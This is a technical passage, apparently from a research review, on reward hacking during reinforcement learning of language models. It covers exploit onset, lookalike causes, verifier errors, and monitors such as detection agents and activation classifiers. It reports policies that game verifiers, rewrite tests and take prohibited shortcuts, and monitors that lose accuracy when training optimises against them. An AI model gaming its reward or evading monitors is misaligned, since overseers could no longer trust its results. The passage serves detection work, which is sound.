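SimHack is missing because the paper shows its onset steps only as curves. The numbers for Huang and colleagues are based on the assumption that each iteration on their curves is one round of sampling.

A peak in an independent score is a particularly indirect sign of when an exploit starts. In the run with GPT-4o-mini, the exploit may have been spreading well before step 200, while real improvements still raised the score more than the exploit lowered it.

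### Why the step numbers are not comparable

The definition of onset alone can move it by dozens of steps, and batch size makes a much bigger difference. The onset at step 450 in the DeepScaleR run is about 11 times as late as the onset at step 40 in the earliest seeded run when measured in steps, but 360 times as late when measured in answers.

Counting answers removes one source of confusion but doesn't give a measure of training progress that holds across all runs, because each answer has less influence on an update from a larger batch. The growth in exploits depends more directly on how many have been rewarded. The engineered judge used by Lyu and colleagues had accepted about 300 exploits by the onset at step 150, which is within the range of their main runs.

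Even that count depends on how far each update moves the policy. The coding runs started with 0.09% exploits, or about 0.23 per step. Lyu and colleagues' formula, fitted to their own runs, would put the onset near step 1,300, but it came after only 80 to 100 steps. The coding runs used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, 70 times the rate in Lyu and colleagues' runs. That ratio overstates the difference, because the coding runs trained a small set of added weights, for which higher rates are usual. The formula had also never been tested at such a low exposure. Still, an onset formula from one training setup can't predict the step in another.

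The onset also depends on the starting policy. The earliest onsets in the table come from a policy that researchers had taught to produce exploits. Without that preparation, the same policy produced only five exploits of the known kinds in 76,800 attempts against a vulnerable judge.

A run that ends without an exploit therefore shows only that none began during that run. The two CHERRL settings without exploitation might have developed it with longer training, as the researchers suggest. The earliest onset in the runs by Huang and colleagues came after about 1.6 million answers. At 256 answers per step, producing that many would take 6,400 steps, more than 20 times the length of the unseeded runs.

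## Similar curves with other causes

Falling response length, falling entropy and a growing gap between reward and accuracy can appear in runs where the policy isn't exploiting the verifier. Replacing the verifier won't help if the cause is the loss function, the data or the evaluation, so those causes are worth checking first.

### Answers that shorten because of the loss function or the data

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, in two runs that differed only in the loss function. The model's answers grew longer with GRPO but became steadily shorter with GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

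GRPO and GSPO both divide an answer's contribution to the loss by its length. This favours short accepted answers, as with short exploits under GRPO, but it also favours long rejected ones, because each token of a long rejected answer counts for less. The paper argues that the two effects roughly balance in GRPO. With its usual settings, GSPO's clipping removes more rejected answers than accepted ones from the update, so the net effect favours short answers.

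The training questions also affect answer length. With GSPO, answers got shorter when the model trained on a set of illustrated science questions but longer when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. Both trained models averaged 43.6% on six benchmarks, up from 39.2% before training. The researchers describe the shortening as a severe restriction on complex reasoning, but the model with shorter answers scored no lower on average. The comparison is imperfect because the two models were trained on different data.

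The paper's method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. Repeating part of a run with a correction like this and the same verifier tests whether the loss function is responsible. If answers still collapse, the collapse has another cause. Checking the distribution of answer lengths is quicker but less conclusive. A bias in the loss should shift most answers gradually, whereas an exploit such as "Thought Process:" adds a separate cluster of very short ones.

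### Rewards that depend only on a label

Length can also collapse when a correct label earns the full reward and reasoning does little to make the label more accurate. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide whether a post breaks a given set of rules. When they rewarded only the correct true-or-false label, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but they attribute this to the shorter answers containing fewer statements that could be wrong.

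*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a more abrupt collapse when Qwen3-8B was trained to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 3, and following the required format earned up to 1 more. Near step 24,000, answers suddenly grew much longer and the reward dropped. Length then fell to 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward returned to its level before step 23,000.

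That recovery helps distinguish this case from a fooled verifier. An exploit that displaces ordinary attempts usually raises the reward above its earlier level. Here the reward only returned to that level, as expected if the reasoning had not been improving the predictions. In the same study, a model fine-tuned to output only the label, without reinforcement learning, scored 77.1%, while the policies that first learned from examples of reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning scored between 68.9% and 71.4%.

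#### Length and entropy falling together

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compares a run that lost its reasoning with one that kept it. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of 5 to 16 numbers, which means picking as many numbers as possible that rise in value without changing their order. It had to report which rows it had picked and how many, but the reward depended only on the count.

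The policy dropped its reasoning within a few updates, and answer length and entropy fell sharply. In a second run, a small bonus for a visible reasoning section kept answers near their original length and entropy higher. The two policies still finished with similar accuracy on both the count and the rows.

The longer answers apparently contained little useful reasoning. Nearly all of them included Python code, compared with 35.1% before training, but the policy didn't work through the code to reach its answer. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict each policy's counts from simple features of the list, such as how often neighbouring numbers rise. These features explained 74% of the variation in the short-answer policy's counts and 87% in the long-answer policy's, but none in the untrained model's, so both policies had probably learned rules of thumb. The fall in length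 and entropy therefore showed that the short-answer policy had changed how it wrote, but not that its answers were worse than the long-answer policy's.

#### Whether "reward hacking" is the right name

Both the moderation paper and the forecasting paper describe the loss of reasoning as reward hacking. The label is defensible because the researchers wanted explanations and the policy earned its reward without providing them. When Mule and colleagues penalized answers under 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, the policy repeated three or four sentences before its prediction, which looks a lot like padding.

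But the verifier rewarded only correct labels, so this was not an exploit of the kind described so far. The reward left out something the researchers cared about. A more accurate verifier of the label would not have helped, because it would have given the same rewards.

In content moderation, Liu, Lu and colleagues added a reward for answers of a suitable length. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.54 for one model, with overlapping confidence intervals, and stayed at 0.49 for another. When they also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, the scores rose to 0.60 and 0.61. Longer answers alone therefore brought little reliable improvement. A language model can supply the quality reward, but then the policy might learn to exploit that judge.

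The most direct test for such a collapse is to check the labels' accuracy on new questions. If it holds while the explanations disappear, the verifier isn't the problem.

### When reward and test accuracy separate

Overfitting can produce the same two curves as an exploit. Liu, Yin and colleagues note that if the reward keeps improving while accuracy on a validation set stalls or declines, the policy may be memorizing its training data. An independent check of the training answers distinguishes the two cases, because memorized correct answers pass it and answers that rely on an exploit fail. Running the training verifier on the validation answers also helps, since an exploit that works on many questions will earn a high reward there too, but memorized answers won't.

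Another cause is a reward that combines several parts. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* used rewards for both correct answers and format, and argues that very small models can overfit to the format while neglecting the task. After this training, Falcon3-1B's accuracy on school mathematics problems averaged 10.9% over three runs, down from 32.9% before training. Llama3.2-1B improved from 26.3% to 36.2% under the same rewards. Plotting each part of the reward separately would show whether the format reward was rising while the correctness reward fell. The test also counted any answer in the wrong format as incorrect, so formatting errors can account for part of a drop in accuracy.

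A checker can also accurately apply the wrong criterion. In a scheduling task, Alam and Rastogi rewarded the policy for sorting activities by finishing time, the first step towards choosing the largest set that doesn't overlap. The policy gave the sorted list as its final answer, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the researchers switched to rewarding correct answers after 10 steps, accuracy recovered. When they switched after 30 steps, accuracy didn't improve, even on the training questions. To recognize this fault, one can check whether a few rewarded answers meet the checker's criterion. If the lists are sorted, the checker works and the criterion is wrong.

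#### Differences in decoding

Accuracy also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model samples unlikely tokens. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* that the test temperature had a large effect on accuracy, and the effect grew as training went on. They sampled training answers at a temperature of 1.0, but tested each policy at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and averaged the results.

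Temperature can have a large effect on accuracy even before training. Egashira and colleagues measured 20.6% accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on their arithmetic task at a temperature of 1.0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Suppose training only made this model more likely to choose the answers it already favoured. The training reward, measured at 1.0, could then rise from about 0.2 towards 0.5, while a test at 0.6 showed little improvement. This would look like an exploit, but the discrepancy would disappear if both measurements used the same temperature. The prompt and the maximum answer length should match too.

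### Verifier errors that delay, limit or destroy learning

A verifier can also make many mistakes without ruining the policy. Egashira and colleagues studied this by starting with a perfect checker and adding one kind of error at a time. They used DAPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on adding and subtracting decimal numbers.

They distinguish four outcomes. In an ideal run, the verifier makes almost no errors. In a delayed run, accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then levels off too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls. The table gives the accuracy on 500 new questions after training. Before training, at a temperature of 1.0, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

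| Error added to the verifier | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct sum | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
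| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning, but the delay could still leave a model well behind after 500 steps. When the verifier randomly rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the ideal run.

Earlier studies also disagree about how much random errors reduce performance. Egashira and colleagues cite Lv and colleagues (2025), who found a small drop with up to 40% of verdicts flipped, and Cai and colleagues (2025), who found a larger drop but could reverse it with a correction that works like a change in the learning rate.

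In the training log, the plateaus look the most like an exploit. When the verifier accepted nearly correct sums, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Most groups then had uniform rewards, and learning stalled. Near misses were technically an exploit, but accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing because getting close to the correct sum requires much of the same arithmetic as getting it right.

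#### Why one word was harmless and another was not

The verifier accepted "Certainly" and "python" equally readily. The policy put "Certainly" at the start of a mostly sound solution, but with "python" it wrote a program and made up the output, because it couldn't run code. In one example it gave −33.054 for a sum whose correct answer was 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would have received from a perfect verifier. If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. A pattern found in the correct answer and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a pattern found only in wrong answers has −0.58.

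They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training OLMo3-7B once with each phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the main outcomes:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

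Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse. With the phrase "reason step by", the policy repeated the prompt's instructions instead of answering. Phrases associated with correct answers spread but led only to a plateau. Rarer phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear, and the policy learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

The last result is hard to reconcile with exposure as Lyu and colleagues define it. At the start, "let me verify" would have appeared in about 15 of the 256 answers per step, and all of the answers containing it would have been accepted. That is far above the exposure of 1.92 that their first exploits needed. One possible reason is that this policy quickly learned to do the sums, so correct answers soon competed with the phrase for reward.

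#### Why the overall error rate failed as a predictor

Before training, the verifier that accepted answers containing "python" had a much lower false positive rate (FPR) than the one that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers, but the policy could raise that rate by writing more code.

A verifier can do more harm even when it makes only a subset of the same errors. The researchers narrowed the range of nearly correct answers that the verifier accepted to just the half above or below the correct sum. This reduced the initial false positive rate but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy towards systematically overestimating or underestimating the sum.

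The outcome also depended on how often the verifier made the error. When it accepted "python" 80% of the time instead of always, training was slow but didn't collapse completely. In the Qwen run, accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word. The starting policy also mattered, because Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training and learned normally with the same faulty verifier.

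These experiments used simple arithmetic and hand-made errors, whereas a language-model verifier may have many overlapping weaknesses. Still, the main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. They suggest tracking the error rates during a run, because the FNR falls when a policy learns to avoid false negatives and the FPR rises when it learns to trigger false positives. If the FPR rises, checked accuracy shows whether the result is a plateau or a collapse.

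### Rising accuracy under a poor reward

Accuracy can also rise when the verifier is unsound. In the Qwen run whose verifier accepted sums within 10% of the correct one, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 69.2%, although the verifier soon accepted nearly every wrong answer. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might have thought the verifier was sound.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports a more extreme case. According to Alam and Rastogi's summary, even rewards that carry no useful information about correctness can improve models that already strongly tend to solve problems in a particular way, notably Qwen models. But Egashira and colleagues cite Zhu and Kang (2026), who found that performance collapsed when the reference answers were random, though wrong answers written by another language model still allowed some improvement.

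The temperature figures suggest how a poor reward could still improve accuracy. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy by 32.7 points without giving it any new information about arithmetic. Training that only makes likely answers more likely could have a similar effect, and entropy would fall as it does in sound runs. It is therefore useful to compare the trained policy with the starting model at several temperatures, and with a control trained on random rewards. If the control improves just as much, the trained policy's improvement is not evidence that the verifier works.

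### Causes and tests

The last column gives the result that points to each cause. Two faults can occur in the same run, so finding one of these causes doesn't rule out an exploit.

| Cause | Curves affected | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function that favours short answers | Length falls, while reward and accuracy may rise | Length recovers with a length-neutral loss and the same verifier |
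| Reward for a bare label | Length and entropy fall, while reward holds or recovers | Labels on new questions stay as accurate as before |
| Reward for the wrong criterion | Reward rises and accuracy falls | Rewarded answers really do meet the checker's criterion |
| Format reward that dominates | Total reward rises and accuracy falls | The correctness part of the reward, plotted alone, stalls or falls |
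| Overfitting | Reward rises while test accuracy stalls or falls | Training answers pass an independent check, but the training verifier rejects many answers to new questions |
| Different decoding settings | Reward and test accuracy disagree | The gap closes when temperature, prompt and length limit match |
| Strict rule-based checker used to measure accuracy | A gap between reward and measured accuracy from the first step | The disputed answers are correct |
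| Random verifier errors | Accuracy rises more slowly | FPR and FNR stay constant during training |
| Systematic false negatives | Accuracy rises late | FNR falls as the policy changes how it writes answers |
| False positives for near misses or harmless phrases | Reward nears its maximum, groups become uniform and accuracy levels off | FPR rises, but checked accuracy doesn't fall |
| Reward with little information about correctness | Accuracy rises and entropy may fall | A control with random rewards improves about as much |

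## Signals that warn before accuracy falls

An exploit can spread quickly once a policy starts using it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a policy trained with GRPO on a number puzzle at first used a prohibited shortcut, peeking, in about 15% of its attempts. Within ten updates, it peeked in every attempt. Someone who checked accuracy every 25 steps could have missed the whole change.

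A useful signal therefore has to change while exploits are still rare and require little enough compute to be measured often. Audits before training can suggest which patterns to look for, and *SimHack* can estimate when to expect them, but neither monitors the run.

### How many answers to read

The simplest method is to read a random sample of the policy's answers. If a share s of all answers are exploits, a sample of n answers contains at least one exploit with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including an exploit, n has to be about 3/s, which is 300 answers if 1% are exploits and 30 if 10% are.

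Detecting the same exploit from an accuracy curve takes far more data. Suppose the policy normally gets 40% of its answers right, and exploits replace right and wrong answers at the same rate. At an exploit share of 1%, accuracy drops by 0.4 percentage points. An accuracy estimate from 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 2.2 points. For a 0.4-point drop to equal two standard errors, each checkpoint would need about 120,000 answers. With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, the drop equals two standard errors only when the exploit share reaches about 11%.

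Reading only accepted answers saves work, because rejected ones earn no reward. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers, 2% of ordinary wrong ones and 90% of exploits. If 1% of all answers are exploits, they make up 2.3% of accepted answers, so reading about 130 accepted answers gives a 95% chance of seeing one.

An independent check can further reduce the number of answers someone has to read. Of those 130 accepted answers, a perfect check would reject about seven, about three of them exploits. A rule-based checker that wrongly rejects 14% of correct answers would reject about 24, again including about three exploits. That is still a short list, and reading it shows what the verifier is getting wrong, which a falling accuracy curve doesn't.

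When the verifier and the check grade the same answers, they agree on most of them, so the reward-correctness gap is also more precise than accuracy. With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, an exploit share of about 2% is enough to move the gap by two standard errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also recommends subtracting the gap measured at the start of training.

These calculations assume that exploits are spread evenly over the questions. If they occur on only a few, sampling one answer to each of many questions works better than sampling whole groups. The reader also has to recognize an exploit, which is easy when the answer is just "Thought Process:" but takes careful checking when it is a full derivation with one wrong sum. Exploits that also fool the independent check never reach the list, so it makes sense to read some of the answers that both the verifier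 and the check accept.

Once an exploit is common, checking a few accepted answers is usually enough to reveal it. At the start of the digit-substitution test by Moya and colleagues, 56% of accepted answers were wrong, so a random sample of five would have included at least one wrong answer 98% of the time.

#### Two measures for rubric rewards

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea of disputed acceptances to single criteria through its exploitation rate. The rate was first measured long before the panel's score stopped rising, and it was already higher with the weaker verifier than it ever became with the stronger one. A threshold between the two levels would have separated the four runs early, but nobody could have known beforehand where to set it. The measure is also expensive, because three leading models judge every criterion for 300 test questions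 at each checkpoint.

The paper's other measure compares the policy's probabilities with and without the rubric in its prompt, and needs no judge. It correlated closely with the panel's score in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97). Because it peaks when the policy stops improving, it is more useful for deciding when to stop training than for finding an exploit that is still rare.

### An agent that searches the training log

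A language model can also read the training logs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the CHERRL runs to test its Reward Hacking Detection Agent, which searches a log for the step at which exploitation began. For each answer, the agent receives the training step, the prompt, the answer, the score used in training and the task's rubric. The researchers withheld the bonus and the ordinary score, which would have revealed the exploit.

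The agent has four groups of tools:

- *Inspect* opens selected steps and answers.
- *Analyze* looks for signs of known exploits, such as words that occur mostly in high-scoring answers.
- *Compute* runs Python code that the agent writes.
- *Reason* keeps track of hypotheses and issues an alert with an onset step and the evidence for it.

In successful searches, the agent compared early and late steps, picked out a suspicious feature, and measured how common it was in between to narrow down when the exploit began. But in one trial, an agent using a different language model looked mainly at the first and last steps and wrongly dated an exploit to step 631, when it had begun around step 116.

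The researchers compared the agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that received the same data but not the specialized tools. They also tested two simple monitors, which read three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table gives the estimated onsets for four of the eight detectors.

| Tasks and rewarded feature | Reference onset (interval) | Agent, Qwen3.5-plus | Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | Simple monitor without scores |
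|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 489 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 157 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 385 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 76 | 96 | no alert |
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 83 | 91 | no alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 459 | 474 | no alert |

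With Qwen3.5-plus, the agent missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the layout run, where the exploit spread slowly. The next table sums the errors over all six runs and averages the costs over four of them.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Total distance outside the intervals | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 | $0.05 |
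| Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 | not reported |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Simple monitor without scores | 217 in three runs | 172 | 3 | $0.003 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 300 in three runs | 255 | 3 | $0.003 |

The fairest test of the specialized tools compares the agent with Claude Code when both use Qwen3.5-plus. The agent's total error was lower, at 120 steps compared with 198, but only because of the VerInstruct run that rewarded certain words. Without that run, the totals are 104 for the agent and 94 for Claude Code. The evidence that the tools help is weak, although the agent did stay closer to the reference intervals.

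#### False alarms and timing

All six test runs contained an exploit, so the results give no false-alarm rate for sound runs. CHERRL also included two runs in which the policy ignored the bonus, which would have been well suited to measuring that rate. Some of the baselines' errors suggest that false alarms could be common. Claude Code with Haiku placed one onset 302 steps too early because answers had become longer, and with Opus it placed another 180 steps too early because of Markdown formatting.

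The agent can also identify the right step but the wrong cause. In the run that rewarded a warm tone, both versions of the agent came within 15 steps of the reference onset, but one gave added commentary as the cause and the other gave wordiness. Someone who used those explanations to fix the reward might have changed the wrong thing.

In the tests, the agent dated exploits in hindsight, by comparing early and late steps in the complete log. Even a perfect estimate of the reference onset would come rather late, since roughly 16% to 24% of answers have earned the bonus by then. Running the agent on the growing log every 25 steps would cost about a dollar over 500 steps, but CHERRL didn't test whether it can find an exploit in a log that ends near the onset.

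### Monitoring internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally for each token. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used them to detect reward hacking while a model was still writing. Their method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune two versions of a model, one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way they will be graded.
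2. Record the activations in the last four layers while each version writes.
3. For each layer, train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes every activation using a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once.
4. Compress those features and train a linear classifier to tell which version produced each token.
5. Average the classifier's probabilities over the tokens and layers, and flag the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

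The researchers tested the monitor on versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 100% reward-hacking examples. They compared its results with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The monitor's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, and its average probability generally rose with the share of reward-hacking examples.

The warning can come before the answer is finished, but this depends on the model. The monitor's probability was highest near the beginning of the reasoning for Llama and rose towards the end for Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues compared separately fine-tuned models rather than successive checkpoints of one run, so their results don't show whether the signal would appear before an exploit spreads in training. All the reward-hacking examples also came from one dataset, and the classifier learned to recognize which version of the model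 produced an answer rather than whether that answer was an exploit.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained their monitor on labels for individual answers instead. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems, many of which let it edit the tests. Their monitor combines activations with simple features of the finished code. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.997 at telling shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem, and it took 8 milliseconds. They also tested a version on unfinished answers, but they note that this doesn't measure how long before a shortcut the signal appears.

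Their finding about failed shortcuts may matter more for early warning. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained to recognize only successful exploits scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at detecting attempts. Training on all attempts raised the scores to between 0.962 and 0.998. Failed attempts can come before successful ones. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the policies tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, mostly stopped trying after about step 10, and succeeded from about step 25. A count of attempts would have given a warning about 25 steps ahead, although the count would also have fallen just before the exploits began to succeed.

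#### Activations followed through training

*From Rebound to Remedy* also tracked activations at every training step, using a method that needs no examples of exploits. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. Scores along this direction separated exploits from other answers almost perfectly (0.97 on the same scale), while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached 0.51 to 0.57.

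The shortcut score stayed flat when the policy couldn't edit the tests, which is some evidence that the score doesn't raise false alarms. When the policy could edit them, the score rose together with the share of exploits, and the paper doesn't report that the score rose first.

A monitor can also become less reliable if training uses its output. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a classifier's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150 when gradients could flow through its score, compared with 0.87–0.90 in the other variants. But when Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on their monitor from the reward, the monitor remained accurate, and the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. Still, it is safer to have at least one monitor that doesn't affect the reward.

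### Lead time across training steps

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured how far ahead such signals appear during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems using incomplete tests with three known loopholes. In one loophole, the tests accepted an object programmed to count as equal to anything it was compared with.

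At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. Two other language models rated the replies. The researchers also looked for matching directions in the policy's activations. Sustained exploitation began at about step 164, when at least 25% of answers were exploits in two consecutive evaluations.

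| What the policy could do | Step in activations | Step in replies | Lead of replies over sustained exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 | 137 steps |
| Predict the tests' verdict | 43 | 47 | 117 steps |
| Explain how a wrong solution could pass | 96 | 103 | 61 steps |

A combined score, the share of known exploits on which the policy did well in all three respects, passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained exploitation began. The score also carried information about later exploitation that the current exploit share did not. When fewer than 5% of answers were exploits but the combined score was high, the exploit share averaged 37% twenty steps later. When 15% to 30% of answers were already exploits but the score was low, it averaged only 25%.

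The lead disappears when measured against accuracy. The policy's pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The combined score therefore passed its threshold about 24 steps after the peak, and the ability to explain loopholes appeared at about the peak. Only the two more general abilities appeared well before it, and a policy might acquire those simply by getting better at programming.

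The method would also be hard to use on a new run. The researchers derived the activation directions from step 200, when exploitation was already common, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. They needed a collection of known exploits, and they call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. With a language model as verifier, the policy might learn that "{" earns a reward without being able to explain why.

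The score can stay high even when the policy has mostly stopped exploiting the reward. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests at step 180, exploits fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the faulty tests, exploitation returned within 22 steps. The score seems to measure how ready the policy is to exploit the tests. It is useful to check before changing a verifier, but it can't replace a count of exploits.

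### One run at four exploit shares

*What Broke & Why* claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks: falling entropy, shrinking reward spread, or spikes in KL divergence and gradient size. It recommends setting limits for these quantities before the run. But that lead time applies to runs where the reward visibly breaks, whereas an exploit makes the reward rise.

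The following example calculates how the usual metrics would respond. It uses the same verifier as the sampling example and the same value for the policy's ordinary accuracy. Each step has 256 answers in groups of eight. Length, entropy and KL divergence follow the assumptions of the earlier entropy example, with 400-token ordinary answers and a 5-token exploit. The uniform-group figures assume that all questions are equally hard.

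| Signal | 0.1% (start) | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers under 20 tokens per step | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5 | 26 | 128 |
| Accepted answers to read for a 95% chance of seeing an exploit | 1,305 | 262 | 66 | 14 | 3 |
| Reward-correctness gap | −0.007 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.083 | +0.446 |
| Verifier reward | 0.393 | 0.395 | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.646 |
| Checked accuracy | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.392 | 0.360 | 0.200 |
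| Mean length in tokens | 399.6 | 398.0 | 392.1 | 360.5 | 202.5 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Entropy over all tokens | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Uniform groups | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

At 0.5%, no average has moved noticeably, but the count of short answers has risen. It takes several steps to be sure of the increase. Ten steps would contain about 13 short answers instead of the usual two or three.

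At 2%, a typical step contains five short answers, so the increase is noticeable almost immediately. The reward-correctness gap has risen by 0.017, about two standard errors if the check covers 1,000 answers per checkpoint. Verifier reward, accuracy and mean length are still within their normal fluctuations.

At 10%, the gap is unmistakable. The reward has risen by 0.05, which looks like ordinary progress, and mean length has fallen by about 40 tokens. Accuracy has fallen four points, still slightly less than two standard errors with 1,000 answers per checkpoint.

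At an exploit share of 50%, accuracy has halved, but nearly all groups still have mixed rewards. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a policy as reward hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers, which in this example happens at a share of about 29%.

The growth equation from *Rate or Fate?* gives a rough estimate of how much time an alarm leaves to react. If the exploit takes 100 steps to grow from 0.5% to 50% of answers, it reaches 2% at about step 73 and 10% at about step 94. An alarm at 2% therefore leaves about 27 steps before the exploit reaches 50%, while one at 10% leaves about six.

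The count of short answers works so well here because the exploit is a short answer. If the exploit were a normal-length answer with invented context, that count and the mean length would stay flat, and KL divergence would rise less. Reading answers and checking them independently would still reveal the exploit, if the reader or the check could detect the error.

### Comparing the signals

The exploit shares for the first ten signals below come from the calculated example and the sampling arithmetic, so they will differ in other runs.

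| Signal | Data needed | Exploit share at which it moves | Exploits it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of very short accepted answers | Lengths and verdicts from the log | 0.5–2% | Those of normal length |
| Reading accepted answers | 262 answers at a share of 0.5%, 66 at 2% | 0.5–2% | Wrong answers that look right |
| Accepted answers that a check rejects | An independent check of about 130 accepted answers | About 1% | Those that also fool the check |
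| Reward-correctness gap | A check of 1,000 answers per checkpoint | About 2% | Those that also fool the check |
| Checked accuracy | A check of 1,000 answers per checkpoint | About 11% | Those offset by real improvement, or that fool the check |
| Mean response length | Lengths from the log | About 10% | Those of normal length, or offset by longer ordinary answers |
| Verifier reward | Rewards from the log | 10–50% | Any whose rise in reward looks like progress |
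| KL divergence | Token probabilities from both models | 10–50% | Those that the starting policy already produced often |
| Uniform groups | Rewards before any filtering | Above 50% | Those that the verifier accepts inconsistently |
| Entropy over all tokens | Token probabilities from the policy | About 90% | Short ones, until they have almost taken over |
| Count of a chosen feature, such as headings | A text search at every step | Depends on how common the feature was before | Those that use a different feature |
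| Detection agent | The full log and a language model | 16–24%, in hindsight | Those that leave no clear pattern in the text |
| Activation classifier | Activations, and usually labelled examples | No measured lead across training steps | Those unlike its training examples |
| Questions put to the policy | Known exploits and models to rate the replies | About 40 steps before a share of 25%, in one study | Unknown exploits, or ones the policy can't explain |
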